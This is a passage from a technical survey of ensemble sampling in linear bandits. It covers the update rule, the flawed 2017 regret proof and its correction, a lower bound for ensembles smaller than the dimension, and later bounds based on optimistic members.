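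5. It updates every member to fit its own perturbed rewards.

The agent draws each $W_t^j$ once and never replaces it, so every member keeps its own slightly altered record of the same events. In a linear bandit whose prior has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/\lambda$ in every direction, step 5 is a ridge regression that penalizes distance from the member's starting point instead of distance from zero:

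$$\tilde\theta_t^j = V_t^{-1}\left(\lambda\tilde\theta_0^j + \sum_{s=1}^{t} X_s\,(Y_s + W_s^j)\right).$$

The agent can compute this without storing old rewards, because the same vector equals

$$\tilde\theta_t^j = V_t^{-1}\left(V_{t-1}\tilde\theta_{t-1}^j + X_t\,(Y_t+W_t^j)\right).$$

The random starting values and the noise added to rewards are both necessary. In the two-armed example from the earlier sections, the prior for each arm has precision 4 and each reward adds 25. After one pull of arm 2 with a reward of 0.5, a member that started at 1.2 for that arm and drew noise of −0.1 has the value $(4\times1.2+25\times0.4)/29\approx0.51$. A member that started at 0.6 and drew noise of 0.3 has the value 0.77. If all members started at the prior mean, they would have identical values for every arm not yet pulled, so uncertainty about those arms would never lead the agent to try them. If members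 had random starting values but no noise in their rewards, their values would converge too quickly. After 100 pulls of an arm, the standard deviation of their values would be 0.0008, while the posterior's is 0.02.

For a neural network, Lu and Van Roy replace the exact regression with a few steps of stochastic gradient descent in each round. The loss is still a squared error on the perturbed rewards plus a penalty on the distance from the member's starting weights.

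### Why a member is a posterior draw when the actions are fixed

Suppose someone fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance. In the linear Gaussian case, each member is then an exact draw from the posterior. To see this, one separates the ridge estimate $\hat\theta_t$ from the perturbations:

$$\tilde\theta_t^j = \hat\theta_t + V_t^{-1}\left(\lambda\tilde\theta_0^j + \sum_{s=1}^{t}X_sW_s^j\right).$$

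Given the rewards, the only random quantities on the right are the starting point and the noise. They are Gaussian with mean zero, so the member is Gaussian with mean $\hat\theta_t$. The starting point has covariance $(\sigma^2/\lambda)I$, and multiplying it by $\lambda$ turns this into $\lambda\sigma^2 I$. The noise in round $s$ adds $\sigma^2X_sX_s^\top$. The covariance of the whole bracket is therefore

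$$\sigma^2\left(\lambda I+\sum_{s=1}^{t}X_sX_s^\top\right)=\sigma^2V_t,$$

and multiplying by $V_t^{-1}$ on both sides gives $\sigma^2V_t^{-1}$. So the member has the distribution $\mathcal{N}(\hat\theta_t,\sigma^2V_t^{-1})$, which is the posterior. Different members use independent noise, so given the rewards they are independent draws.

Lu and Van Roy note that earlier work on Gaussian sampling already contained this result. The result depends on matching the perturbations to the prior and the reward noise. If the agent doubled the variance of both perturbations, the members would be draws from a distribution with twice the posterior's covariance, which is one way to implement the variance inflation discussed earlier.

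### What changes when the ensemble chooses the actions

The derivation treats the actions $X_s$ as constants. In ensemble sampling they depend on the members, and this causes two problems.

One is that the agent reuses the same noise. In the two-armed example, once the estimate for arm 2 has settled near 0.5, exact sampling has a fresh 21% chance of trying arm 1 in every round. In an ensemble, each member's value for arm 1 stays at its starting point until the agent pulls that arm. Each member has a 21% chance of starting above 0.5, and if none does, the agent may never try arm 1. Ignoring the noise in the members' values for arm 2, the chance that none does is about $0.79^m$, or 30% with five members and 0.9% with twenty. Even with twenty members, the runs that get stuck add about 850 to the expected regret over a million rounds, compared with a total of about 11 for exact sampling. This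 part of the regret is linear in $T$ for any fixed $m$, but it shrinks quickly as $m$ grows. In this example, ten more members offset a tenfold longer horizon.

The other problem is that the agent's actions carry information about the noise. Suppose that the prior is wide enough to ignore, that the value of arm 2 has settled at 0.5, and that arm 1 has returned a single reward of 0.6. The posterior for arm 1 has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.2, and exact sampling would pick arm 1 in 69% of rounds. An agent with only one member gives arm 1 the value $0.6+W$, where $W$ is the noise. If $W$ is below −0.1, the agent never pulls arm 1 again. Given that the agent has stopped pulling arm 1, $W$ therefore has a mean of −0.23 instead of zero, and the member's value for arm 1 is no longer a draw from the posterior because it must be below 0.5.

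If an agent with several members has abandoned arm 1, every member must have drawn noise below −0.1, so members that were initially independent are dependent given the history. This coupling often helps the agent, because a single member with a high value for arm 1 is enough to keep the agent pulling that arm, and every member then learns from the rewards. With five members, the chance that all of them draw noise below −0.1 is about 0.3%.

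Ensemble sampling is hard to analyze. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári, 2023) explains that the usual proofs for randomized exploration rely on an agent that first fits a model to the past and then perturbs it with fresh noise, so the distribution of the model given the past is known exactly. In ensemble sampling, that distribution is only implicit because it depends on how earlier noise influenced earlier actions.

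### The 2017 bound

Lu and Van Roy's theorem covers linear bandits with $K$ actions, a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise. Let $\Delta$ be the largest gap, between the best action and the worst, and let $\epsilon$ be any positive number. If

$$m \ge \frac{4K}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{4KT}{\epsilon^3},$$

the theorem claims that in every environment $\theta$

$$R_{\text{ensemble}}(T,\theta) \le R_{\text{Thompson}}(T,\theta) + \epsilon\Delta T.$$

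An ensemble of this size would thus lose at most $\epsilon\Delta$ more per round than exact Thompson sampling. Lu and Van Roy emphasize that $m$ needs to grow only logarithmically with the horizon. They say that exact Thompson sampling in a sense relies on $T$ models, one per round, and that a useful ensemble should have far fewer.

However, the constants are large. With $K=10$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $T=10{,}000$, the requirement is $400{,}000\times\log(4\times10^{11})$, or about 10.7 million members, which is more than a thousand per round. An agent that picked uniformly from that many members would reuse one in only about five of the 10,000 rounds. The next table shows the requirement for other values with ten arms.

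| Extra loss per round, as a share of $\Delta$ | Members for 10,000 rounds | Members for 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,400 | 3,100 |
| 0.1 | 79,000 | 98,000 |
| 0.01 | 10.7 million | 12.5 million |
| 0.001 | 1.3 billion | 1.5 billion |

Over 10,000 rounds, the requirement is smaller than the number of rounds only if the agent is allowed to lose an extra $\Delta/4$ per round. An agent that picks arms at random loses about $\Delta/2$ per round when the means are evenly spread.

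The required ensemble size grows logarithmically in $T$ only when $\epsilon$ is fixed, and the regret bound is then linear in $T$. To keep the extra regret at order $\sqrt{T}$, $\epsilon$ has to shrink like $1/\sqrt{T}$, which makes the required ensemble grow slightly faster than $T$. In the table, going from $\epsilon=0.01$ at 10,000 rounds to $\epsilon=0.001$ at a million multiplies the ensemble size by about 140.

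### How the proof handles the coupling, and where it fails

Let $p_t(a)$ be the posterior probability that action $a$ is best, and let $\hat p_t(a)$ be the share of ensemble members under which it is best. The proof has three steps.

1. **Fixed actions.** If the actions are fixed in advance, $\hat p_t$ consists of the observed frequencies in $m$ independent draws from $p_t$. By Sanov's theorem, a standard result on such frequencies, the probability that $\mathrm{KL}(\hat p_t,p_t)$ is at least $\epsilon$ is at most $(m+1)^Ke^{-m\epsilon}$.
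2. **All action sequences at once.** The ensemble may produce any sequence of actions, so the proof adds up the failure probabilities of all of them. With ten arms there are $10^{10{,}000}$ sequences of 10,000 actions, and a sum over so many would require $m$ to grow in proportion to $T$. Lu and Van Roy avoid this by attaching the noise to the first, second and later pulls of each arm instead of to the rounds. The order of the pulls then does not matter, and only the pull counts do. There are at most about $10^{40}$ combinations of these.
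3. **From probabilities to regret.** If $\hat p_t$ is close to $p_t$, one can pair each action of the ensemble with a draw from $p_t$ so that the two nearly always agree. A disagreement costs at most $\Delta$. The remaining loss is that of an agent that draws its actions from $p_t$, and the proof takes this to be the regret of Thompson sampling.

*An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (Qin, Wen and colleagues, 2022), whose coauthors include both Lu and Van Roy, found that the end of step 3 is wrong. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the original paper, had called the proof sound. The proof equates the loss from drawing actions from $p_t$ with Thompson sampling's regret, but $p_t$ is the posterior given the rewards that the *ensemble* collected. An agent that had used Thompson sampling from the start would have taken other actions, seen other rewards and held a different posterior.

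The difference can be very large. In a run of the two-armed example where no member ever favors arm 1, the posterior given that run's data still picks arm 2 with probability 79%, because the data contain nothing about arm 1. Drawing from this posterior in every round would incur regret of about 79,000 over a million rounds, compared with about 11 for real Thompson sampling. Phan and colleagues measured the same effect in swap tests with under-exploring agents.

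According to Janz and colleagues, Lu and Van Roy confirmed the flaw in an updated version of their paper. The inequality is therefore unproved, though it may still be true. The same objection affects Phan and colleagues' result for ensembles. Qin and colleagues attribute the sublinear regret in that result mainly to forced exploration. The first two steps are correct, and Qin and colleagues use them in their own proof.

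### The first experiments

Lu and Van Roy's simulations do not depend on the proof. In a Gaussian bandit with 50 independent arms, they found that regret per round came closer to that of exact sampling as the ensemble grew. They also measured how many members an agent needs for its regret per round to be within 0.03 of exact sampling's after 2,000 rounds. That number seemed to grow more slowly than the number of arms, whereas the number required by the theorem grows slightly faster than the number of arms. For 50 arms with standard normal means, the theorem would require more than 100 million members.

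Another NeurIPS reviewer noticed that the ensembles did better than Thompson sampling in the early rounds and worse later, and asked why. Under-exploration is a likely explanation. A small ensemble never plays most of the 50 arms, so it avoids the regret of trying them but may miss the best one.

In a second set of experiments, the mean rewards came from small neural networks with 100 actions and 100 input features. When the network was a single neuron, an ensemble of ten models had lower regret than the best-tuned agent that explored by occasionally picking a random action. With 50 models, the regret was lower by orders of magnitude. When the network had a hidden layer of 50 units, an ensemble with a moderate number of models again did better than random exploration. It also did better than dropout, which varies one network's predictions by switching off random units.

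### A bound on Bayesian regret

Qin and colleagues avoid the error of 2017 by bounding Bayesian regret directly instead of comparing the ensemble with a separate run of Thompson sampling. Their first result applies to any agent in a linear bandit with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise. Let $\bar p_t(a)$ be the probability that the agent picks action $a$, given its past actions and rewards. Then

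$$BR(T)\le \iota\sqrt{dT\,H(A^*)}+\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_a\left(\sqrt{\bar p_t(a)}-\sqrt{p_t(a)}\right)^2\right]}.$$

Here $H(A^*)$ is the prior entropy of the best action, as in the information-theoretic bound for K arms. The factor $\iota$ depends only on the prior variances and the noise, while $\eta$ grows at most like $\sqrt{\min(d,\log K)}$. The inner sum is the squared Hellinger distance between the distribution of the agent's action and the posterior distribution of the best action. Like the summed-error bound of the previous section, this result already accounts for poor-quality data.

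The proof splits the expected loss in each round into two parts. Let $r_a$ be the posterior mean reward of action $a$, and $r_a^*$ its mean reward given that $a$ is the best action. One part is

$$G_t=\sum_a\sqrt{\bar p_t(a)\,p_t(a)}\;(r_a^*-r_a).$$

This part can be large only if the agent tends to pick actions whose expected reward depends strongly on whether they are the best. The rewards of such actions give information about the best action $A^*$, and the agent can gain at most $H(A^*)$ of this information in total. That gives the first term of the bound, which is the same as the known bound for exact Thompson sampling. The rest of the loss is at most $\eta$ times the Hellinger distance, which is zero for exact sampling because then $\bar p_t=p_t$.

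For an ensemble, the first two steps of the 2017 proof bound the distance, and the result is

$$BR(T)\le \iota\sqrt{dT\,H(A^*)}+\eta\,T\sqrt{\frac{K\log(6Tm)}{m}}.$$

As $m$ grows, the second term goes to zero and the bound becomes that of exact Thompson sampling.

The number of actions $K$ appears in the bound because the proof estimates a separate probability for each action. There are up to $(m+1)^K$ ways to group the $m$ members by which of the $K$ actions is best under each member's model, and about $T^K$ combinations of pull counts. The logarithm of either number is proportional to $K$, and dividing by $m$ gives the fraction under the root.

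For the second term to be no larger than the first, ignoring logarithms and constants, $T\sqrt{K/m}$ must be at most $\sqrt{dT}$. This requires

$$m\ge\frac{KT}{d}.$$

The agent needs one ensemble member per round when the arms are independent, since then $d=K$, but a hundred per round when 1,000 actions share ten features.

Constants and logarithms raise the requirement further. For ten independent arms with standard normal priors and noise, over 10,000 rounds, the first term is about 960. The second term is about 6,200 with 10,000 members and falls to 960 only with about 500,000. With 30 members, the second term is about 96,000, although an agent that picked arms at random would lose only about 15,400. The bound is uninformative for this bandit until the ensemble has about 1,700 members. Yet Qin and colleagues point out that ensembles of 30 or fewer have outperformed other leading methods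 in many practical problems.

Part of this discrepancy comes from how the proof bounds the mismatch. If the actions were fixed in advance, each member would be an exact posterior draw, and $\bar p_t$, which averages over the members' noise, would equal $p_t$ for any $m$. So the mismatch between $\bar p_t$ and $p_t$ comes only from the members' effect on the actions. But the proof bounds it by the distance between $\hat p_t$ and $p_t$, which also includes the sampling error of $m$ draws and would be positive even with fixed actions.

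Qin and colleagues conjecture that $d$ could replace $K$ in the second term, which would matter most for large action sets. Janz and colleagues consider a bandit whose actions fill a ball in $d$ dimensions. Applying the bound to this bandit requires replacing the ball with a finite grid of about $2^{d-1}$ actions, or about 520,000 in 20 dimensions, so the required ensemble size grows exponentially with $d$.

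### The cost of an ensemble that grows with the horizon

An ensemble spares the agent from refitting a model in every round. The alternative is perturbed-history exploration, in which the agent draws fresh noise for all its past rewards in each round, fits one new model to the perturbed rewards and acts on that model. This takes more computation as data accumulate, but it never reuses noise.

The next table compares the work each method requires over 10,000 rounds, assuming that a refit passes through the data once. One unit of work is training one model on one observation.

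| Method | Units of work | Models in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting one model in every round | 50 million | 1 |
| Ensemble of 30 | 300,000 | 30 |
| Ensemble of 10,000 (one per round) | 100 million | 10,000 |
| Ensemble of 10.7 million (2017 bound) | 107 billion | 10.7 million |

With one member per round, the ensemble takes twice as much work as refitting, and the agent has to store 10,000 models instead of 10,000 observations. If each model is a network with a million weights, the agent stores ten billion numbers. Refitting a neural network usually takes many passes through the data, which would favor the ensemble, but the agent would still have to store every model. Janz and colleagues write that an ensemble whose size is linear in $T$ "largely defeats the purpose of ensemble sampling".

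At this size the two methods are also nearly the same algorithm. *Improved Regret of Linear Ensemble Sampling* (Lee and Oh, 2024) shows that linear perturbed-history exploration is a special case of linear ensemble sampling with $T$ members. An agent with $T$ members can use each one in only one round. The member's noise has then not influenced any action before that round, so in the linear Gaussian case the derivation for fixed actions applies and the member is an exact posterior draw. In that case the agent is doing Thompson sampling with all its samples prepared in advance.

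An agent that does not know $T$ cannot choose such an ensemble at the start. It could add members as it goes, but it would have to fit each new member to all the past rewards with new noise. If it added one per round, it would do all the work of refitting and also have to update the older members. Janz and colleagues' frequentist bound needs only on the order of $d\log T$ members, but they must also fix $m$ in advance. They mention the standard workaround of restarting the algorithm with twice the horizon each time the old one runs out, but consider it somewhat unsatisfactory.

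## Why an ensemble smaller than the dimension can fail

The published bounds require far more ensemble members than people use in practice, but in some linear bandits no proof can reduce that number to a handful. In *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling*, Janz and colleagues show that an ensemble with at most half as many members as features can have linear regret, whatever noise level the designer chooses.

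### The lower bound

In their example, the agent can play any vector of length at most one (the unit ball), and $\theta^*$ has length one. The best action is then $\theta^*$ itself, with a mean reward of 1. The agent draws $m \le d/2$ starting points independently from any distribution. For some $\theta^*$, with probability at least one half, the agent's total loss after $T$ rounds is at least

$$\frac{T}{4} \quad \text{for every } T \ge 1.$$

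This is the loss in a single run, so frequentist regret, which averages over runs, is at least $T/8$. The choice of $\theta^*$ depends only on the distribution of the starting points, so the same $\theta^*$ gives this bound at every noise level and every ridge penalty $\lambda$. The theorem also specifies how the agent breaks ties. If the member it picks is the zero vector, all actions look equally good, and the agent plays the zero vector.

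Exact Thompson sampling does not fail on this action set. Abeille and colleagues showed that its regret on a ball is of order $d\sqrt{T}\log T$.

### The proof

Let $U$ be the span of the starting points, meaning all the vectors made by scaling and adding them. For example, two starting points in three-dimensional space span a plane. With $m$ members, $U$ has at most $m$ dimensions.

1. **The first action lies in $U$.** On the unit ball, the best action for a member is the vector of length one that points in the same direction as the member.
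2. **Every update stays in $U$.** The new reward and its noise only add a multiple of the action just played. The agent then multiplies by $V_t^{-1}$. The matrix $V_t$ is $\lambda I$, which only rescales a vector, plus terms that add multiples of past actions. It therefore maps $U$ to itself, and so does its inverse. All members remain in $U$, and so does the next action.
3. **The missing part of $\theta^*$ costs reward.** Let $\varphi$ be the angle between $\theta^*$ and $U$. The best action in $U$ has a mean reward of $\cos\varphi$, so the agent loses at least $1-\cos\varphi$ in every round.
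4. **The angle is usually large.** Suppose $\theta^*$ points in a uniformly random direction. Because $U$ takes up at most half of the dimensions, at least half of the squared length of $\theta^*$ lies outside it with probability at least one half. In that case $\cos\varphi \le 1/\sqrt2$, and the loss per round is at least 0.29, which Janz and colleagues round down to 1/4.
5. **Some fixed $\theta^*$ works.** Step 4 gives a probability averaged over all directions of $\theta^*$. If the average is at least one half, the probability is at least one half for some particular $\theta^*$.

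If the starting points come from a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, $U$ is equally likely to miss any direction. By symmetry, the bound then holds for every $\theta^*$ of length one, not only for the bad parameter in Step 5. Bayesian regret is therefore linear too, even when the prior and the noise model are correct.

### Two features and one member

Suppose that $d = 2$, $m = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$. The member starts at $(1, 0)$, and the true parameter is $(0.5, 0.87)$, which is 60 degrees away. In the first round the agent plays $(1,0)$. Say it receives a reward of 0.5 and adds noise of 0.1. The member becomes

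$$\left(\frac{1 + 0.5 + 0.1}{2},\; 0\right) = (0.8,\; 0).$$

Further rewards move the first coordinate toward 0.5, its true value. The second coordinate stays at zero because the agent never plays an action that would change it. The agent loses at least half of the best possible reward in every round, which adds up to at least 5,000 units over 10,000 rounds.

The agent's data don't reveal the problem, because its predictions for the action it plays become accurate. But it predicts a reward of zero for $(0,1)$, when the true mean is 0.87. A second ensemble member on the same line would make the same prediction, so safety checks that rely on disagreement between members would not detect the error either.

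With one member and two features, the unavoidable loss can be small by chance. If the starting direction is random, the angle is uniformly distributed between 0 and 90 degrees. It is at least 60 degrees in a third of runs, but in about 9% of runs it is below 8 degrees, which makes the unavoidable loss less than 1%.

### A hundred features and fifty members

In high dimensions, the loss depends much less on the random seed, so restarting with another one would rarely help. With $d = 100$ and $m = 50$, the share of the squared length of $\theta^*$ that lies inside $U$ has mean one half and standard deviation 0.07. In about 95% of runs this share is between 0.36 and 0.64, so the smallest possible loss per round is between 0.2 and 0.4. It is at least 1/4 in about 81% of runs, compared with the 50% that the theorem guarantees.

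### From half the dimension up to the dimension

The theorem stops at $m = d/2$, but the first three steps of its proof hold for any $m$. If $\theta^*$ points in a random direction, the average of $\cos^2\varphi$ is at most $m/d$. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, so

$$\text{average loss per round} \ge 1-\sqrt{\frac{m}{d}}.$$

This is a deduction from the proof, not a published theorem. It implies linear regret for every $m < d$, with a slope that shrinks to zero as $m$ approaches $d$. For $d = 100$, the next table also gives the number of rounds after which this loss exceeds $d\sqrt{T}$, a rough benchmark for exact sampling that leaves out constants and logarithms.

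| Members | Average loss per round (at least) | Rounds until the total exceeds $d\sqrt{T}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 | 21,000 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 117,000 |
| 90 | 0.051 | 3.8 million |
| 99 | 0.005 | 400 million |

An experiment of ordinary length could therefore miss the failure when $m$ is only slightly below $d$. In a short run, a small ensemble might even have lower regret than exact sampling because it explores fewer directions.

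The formula also gives the smallest ensemble that could meet a given target loss. When $d = 100$, an average loss of at most 0.1 per round requires at least 81 members. Lu and Van Roy conjectured in 2017 that a multiple of $d\log d$ members would be enough to keep the extra loss per round small. The lower bound is compatible with this conjecture and shows that the required number of members could not be much smaller than $d$.

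At $m = d$, Gaussian starting points span the whole space, so the argument no longer implies any loss. But $d$ members can still be too few. In the two-armed example of the previous section, which has only two dimensions, an ensemble of five had a 30% chance of containing no member that favored the better arm.

### Why more noise does not help

Widening the posterior fixes linear Thompson sampling because each draw varies in every direction, including those in which the agent has no data. In an ensemble, however, the agent multiplies the reward noise by the action it has just played, so the noise changes the members only along directions in $U$. The members do not vary outside $U$, and scaling up the noise adds no variation there.

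More noise can increase the loss. In the two-feature example, if the noise has standard deviation 1, the member's first coordinate after 100 rounds has a mean of about 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.1, so its sign is almost certainly right. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the coordinate has about a 31% chance of being negative. When it is negative, the agent plays $(-1, 0)$ and loses 1.5 instead of 0.5.

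Janz and colleagues note that a larger ensemble and more noise both increase exploration, and they recommend raising the noise because it adds no computation. On the unit ball, this advice applies only once the ensemble members span the whole space.

Noise cannot replace random starting points either. If all members started at zero and the agent broke the initial tie by playing a random direction, all later actions would lie on the line through zero in that direction, however large the ensemble.

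### Variants that remain stuck

The proof uses very little about how the agent picks a member, so it extends to several other algorithms. These extensions are also inferences.

In their earlier paper, Janz and colleagues add or subtract each member's perturbation at random. This doesn't affect the argument, because reversing the sign of a vector in $U$ leaves it in $U$. They also discuss an agent that acts on whichever member predicts the highest reward. That agent's action is still the best one for some member, so it lies in $U$.

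*Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) combines all the members with fresh random weights in every round. This gives the agent infinitely many models to act on, but every combination of vectors in $U$ is also in $U$. With fewer than $d$ members, a unit ball and a prior with equal variance in every direction, the agent would have the same problem. The paper's guarantee is for an ensemble with on the order of $d\log T$ members, which avoids it.

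Playing each coordinate direction once before starting does not fix this either. It changes the design matrix from $\lambda I$ to $(\lambda+1)I$, which still only rescales vectors. From then on the agent stays in a new subspace of at most $m+1$ dimensions, spanned by its estimate at that point and the members' perturbations. This subspace is better than the old one only if the estimate already points roughly toward $\theta^*$. With 100 features, 50 members and noise of variance one, the agent still loses about 0.29 per round after one pull per direction, and about 0.13 per round after a hundred pulls per direction, which take 10,000 rounds.

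### Changes that escape the argument

The argument does not apply if the agent sometimes plays an action outside the span, which can happen in several ways. However, playing such actions does not by itself guarantee low regret.

The original algorithm of Lu and Van Roy allows any Gaussian prior. If the prior variances are 1 and 0.25, a reward for the action $(0.71, 0.71)$ moves a member along $(0.71, 0.18)$, off the line it started on. Stretching the ball into an ellipsoid also moves members off their lines, because the best action no longer points in the same direction as the member.

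When the list of actions is finite, a single ensemble member can explore several arms, although it may still get stuck before it finds the best one. In a three-armed bandit, for example, a member whose initial value estimates are $(0.3, 0.8, 0.5)$ pulls arm 2 first, then switches to arm 3 if the rewards bring its estimate for arm 2 below 0.5.

If the actions form a fine grid that approximates the ball, the agent learns about missing directions only slowly. When every action it plays is within 0.01 of $U$, each pull gives at most $0.01^2$ times as much information about a missing direction as a pull in that direction would. The agent then needs at least 10,000 rounds to learn as much as it would from one such pull.

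If the actions change between rounds, with each round offering a few random vectors, the best of them for a given member will almost never lie exactly in $U$. The ridge estimate then gradually learns about every direction. But in any round the members' perturbations still span at most $m$ dimensions, so when $m < d$ all the perturbations are zero in some direction. The upper bounds of Li and colleagues and of Janz and colleagues require enough variation in every direction, so their proofs don't cover ensembles this small. The lower bound doesn't cover changing actions either, so how well such ensembles perform remains an open question. This case matters in practice because a recommendation system, for example, usually chooses from a changing list.

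**Continued random exploration.** The argument also does not apply to Phan and colleagues' forced exploration if the random actions come from the whole ball, because the estimate then eventually becomes accurate in every direction. This exploration continues indefinitely, unlike the short initial phase above.

Exact Thompson sampling avoids this failure with only one fresh draw per round, so the failure comes from reusing a few random directions, not from keeping few models in memory. Occasionally redrawing an ensemble also brings in new directions. Hwang and Oh (2026) do this in *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles*. They cite the lower bound as a barrier for ensemble sampling, but its proof does not apply to their algorithm, and their experiments on the ball all use more ensemble members than dimensions.

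## How many ensemble members are enough in linear bandits

An ensemble with at most $d/2$ members can fail on the unit ball. The early guarantees required at least about one member per round, but four later papers show that a number much closer to the dimension than to the horizon is enough. All four use the same argument, that regret stays low if, in every round, the agent has a fair chance of picking an optimistic member, one whose best predicted reward is at least the true best reward.

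### From optimistic members to a regret bound

In *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling*, Janz and colleagues build each member by adding a perturbation to the ridge estimate:

$$\tilde\theta_t^j=\hat\theta_t+\nu\beta_t V_t^{-1}S_t^j,\qquad S_t^j=\sqrt\lambda\,\zeta^j+\sum_{s=1}^{t}X_sW_s^j.$$

The starting vector $\zeta^j$ and the noise $W_s^j$ are standard normal. The constant $\nu$ sets the noise level relative to the confidence radius

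$$\beta_t=\sqrt\lambda+\sqrt{2\log\frac1\delta+\log\frac{\det V_t}{\lambda^d}}.$$

If the actions and $\theta^*$ have length at most one and the reward noise has light tails, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the distance from $\hat\theta_t$ to $\theta^*$ in the norm of $V_t$ is at most $\beta_t$ in every round $t$. The radius $\beta_t$ is at most of order $\sqrt{d\log T}$ and is smaller when the agent has explored few directions.

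Let $x^*$ be the truly best action. The agent underestimates its reward by at most $\beta_t\|x^*\|_{V_t^{-1}}$, so a member is optimistic whenever its perturbation adds at least that much. With $u=V_t^{-1}x^*$, this condition becomes

$$\frac{\langle u,S_t^j\rangle}{\|u\|_{V_t}}\ge\frac1\nu.$$

If the actions were fixed in advance, the left side would be a standard normal variable. About 16% of members would then pass the test with $\nu=1$, and about 49% with $\nu=40$, the value in the theorem. The agent does not know $x^*$, and $V_t$ changes as it learns, so the proof requires enough members to pass in every direction $u$.

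The lemma that turns this share into a regret bound is as follows. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a share of at least $p$ of the members passes the test in every direction and every round. Then, with probability at least $1-4\delta$, regret is at most

$$\frac{2\nu}{p}\,r_T\,\beta_T\left(2\sqrt{2dT\log\left(1+\frac{T}{d\lambda}\right)}+\text{a smaller term}\right),$$

where $r_T$, of order $\sqrt{d\log T}$, bounds the length of the scaled perturbations $V_t^{-1/2}S_t^j$. Multiplying the three factors of $\sqrt d$ gives $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, up to logarithms.

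The argument behind the lemma has four steps.

1. In each round, the agent acts on an optimistic member with probability at least $p$.
2. An optimistic member predicts at least the true best reward for the action it chooses. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which it overestimates that action, which is roughly $\nu r_T\beta_T\|X_t\|_{V_{t-1}^{-1}}$ or less.
3. The norms $\|X_t\|_{V_{t-1}^{-1}}$ add up to at most order $\sqrt{dT\log T}$, because every pull reduces the uncertainty in its own direction.
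4. When the agent picks a member that is not optimistic, the proof compares it with the optimistic members the agent might have picked. This comparison costs the factor $1/p$.

### One optimistic member and random signs

In *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits*, Janz and colleagues gave the first rigorous frequentist regret bound for an ensemble whose size grows only logarithmically with the horizon. With on the order of $d\log T$ members, regret is at most of order $d^{5/2}\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, for any bounded action set, finite or infinite.

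Unlike the original, their agent uses uniform noise on $[-1,1]$ and a random sign. In every round it picks a member, then flips a fair coin to decide whether to add that member's perturbation to the ridge estimate or subtract it, so the $m$ perturbations give $2m$ models. If adding a perturbation lowers the predicted reward of the best action by 1.3, subtracting it raises the prediction by 1.3, so a large perturbation in either direction can produce an optimistic model.

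Oddly, the bound is proportional to $m^{3/2}$, so adding members makes it worse. The proof controls only the largest perturbation in each direction, so it guarantees one optimistic model but not a fixed share of optimistic models. The chance of picking that one model is about $1/m$. Dividing by this chance gives a factor of $m$, and a loose bound on the length of the perturbations gives another $\sqrt m$. Janz and colleagues say a better analysis might remove the factor of $m$.

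One optimistic model would be enough if the agent always acted on the model with the highest prediction. The same proof gives a regret bound of $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ for that rule. But the agent must then find the best action under every model in each round, and this search can take more computation than any other part of the algorithm when the action set is complicated.

### Perturbed-history exploration and finite lists of actions

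Lee and Oh proved a $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ regret bound while still picking members at random, using on the order of $K\log T$ members for a fixed list of $K$ actions. As in the earlier bounds, $K\log T$ is roughly the logarithm of the number of combinations of pull counts. This size is reasonable for a short list of actions, but a grid of $2^{29}$ actions on the ball in 30 dimensions would need nearly five billion members for 10,000 rounds, even with a constant of one.

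By treating perturbed-history exploration as an ensemble with one member per round, they also proved a bound of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ for it on any bounded action set. Its model after $t$ rounds is

$$\tilde\theta_t=V_t^{-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t}X_s\,(Y_s+W_{t,s}).$$

The agent redraws the noise $W_{t,s}$ on every past reward in each round.

Fresh noise makes the analysis easier when there are $K$ actions. Given the past, the perturbation of each action's predicted reward is Gaussian, with standard deviation at most $\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ when the noise has variance one. The largest of $K$ such perturbations is typically about $\sqrt{2\log K}$ standard deviations, whereas the whole perturbation vector has length about $\sqrt d$. Replacing $r_T$ by $\sqrt{\log K}$ in the lemma gives regret of order $d\sqrt{T\log K}$. According to Hwang and Oh, earlier work had proved this rate for perturbed-history exploration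 and Thompson sampling, but not for ensembles, whose old noise has already influenced the actions.

### Reading the perturbations as Brownian motions

With Gaussian noise and no random signs, Janz and colleagues obtain $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ from an ensemble of order $d\log T$, for any fixed bounded set of actions. The theorem requires

$$m\ge 2000\,d\log\frac T\delta,$$

with $\nu=40$ and $\lambda\ge80$, and the proof guarantees that at least a tenth of the members are optimistic. Unlike the earlier bound, this one does not grow with $m$.

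**The clock.** Fix a direction $u$ of length one and follow $\langle u,S_t^j\rangle$ for each member $j$. It starts as a Gaussian variable with variance $\lambda$, and round $s$ adds $\langle u,X_s\rangle W_s^j$. A Brownian motion $B$ is a continuous random path that starts at zero, and its change over any stretch of time is Gaussian, with variance equal to the length of the stretch, and independent of the path so far. One can therefore run $m$ Brownian motions for a time $\lambda$, and then let each of them continue for a time $\langle u,X_s\rangle^2$ in round $s$. This gives

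$$\langle u,S_t^j\rangle=B^j\left(\|u\|_{V_t}^2\right),\qquad \|u\|_{V_t}^2=\lambda+\sum_{s=1}^{t}\langle u,X_s\rangle^2.$$

Suppose $\lambda=1$ and $u=(0,1)$. The clock starts at 1. If the agent plays $(1,0)$, the clock stays at 1, because that action gives no information about the second feature. If the agent then plays $(0.6,0.8)$, the clock advances by $0.8^2=0.64$.

The motions remain independent even though the agent's past noise influences how far the clock advances, because the agent chooses $X_s$ before it draws the new noise $W_s^j$. To prove this, Janz and colleagues fill in a random path between successive readings and apply classical theorems about martingales whose clock runs at a random speed.

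In the two-armed example, an agent that drew low noise for arm 1 stopped pulling it, so the noise it was left with was biased downward. In the Brownian picture, this corresponds to stopping the clock while the motion is low. The agent can choose when to stop the clock but cannot change the motions, so it is enough to show that, at every time the clock could reach, a good share of the motions is high.

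This works only if all members share one clock. They do in linear ensemble sampling, because every member multiplies its noise by the same action. With separate clocks, each motion could stop at its own worst moment, depending on the history, and the share of optimistic members could fall much further.

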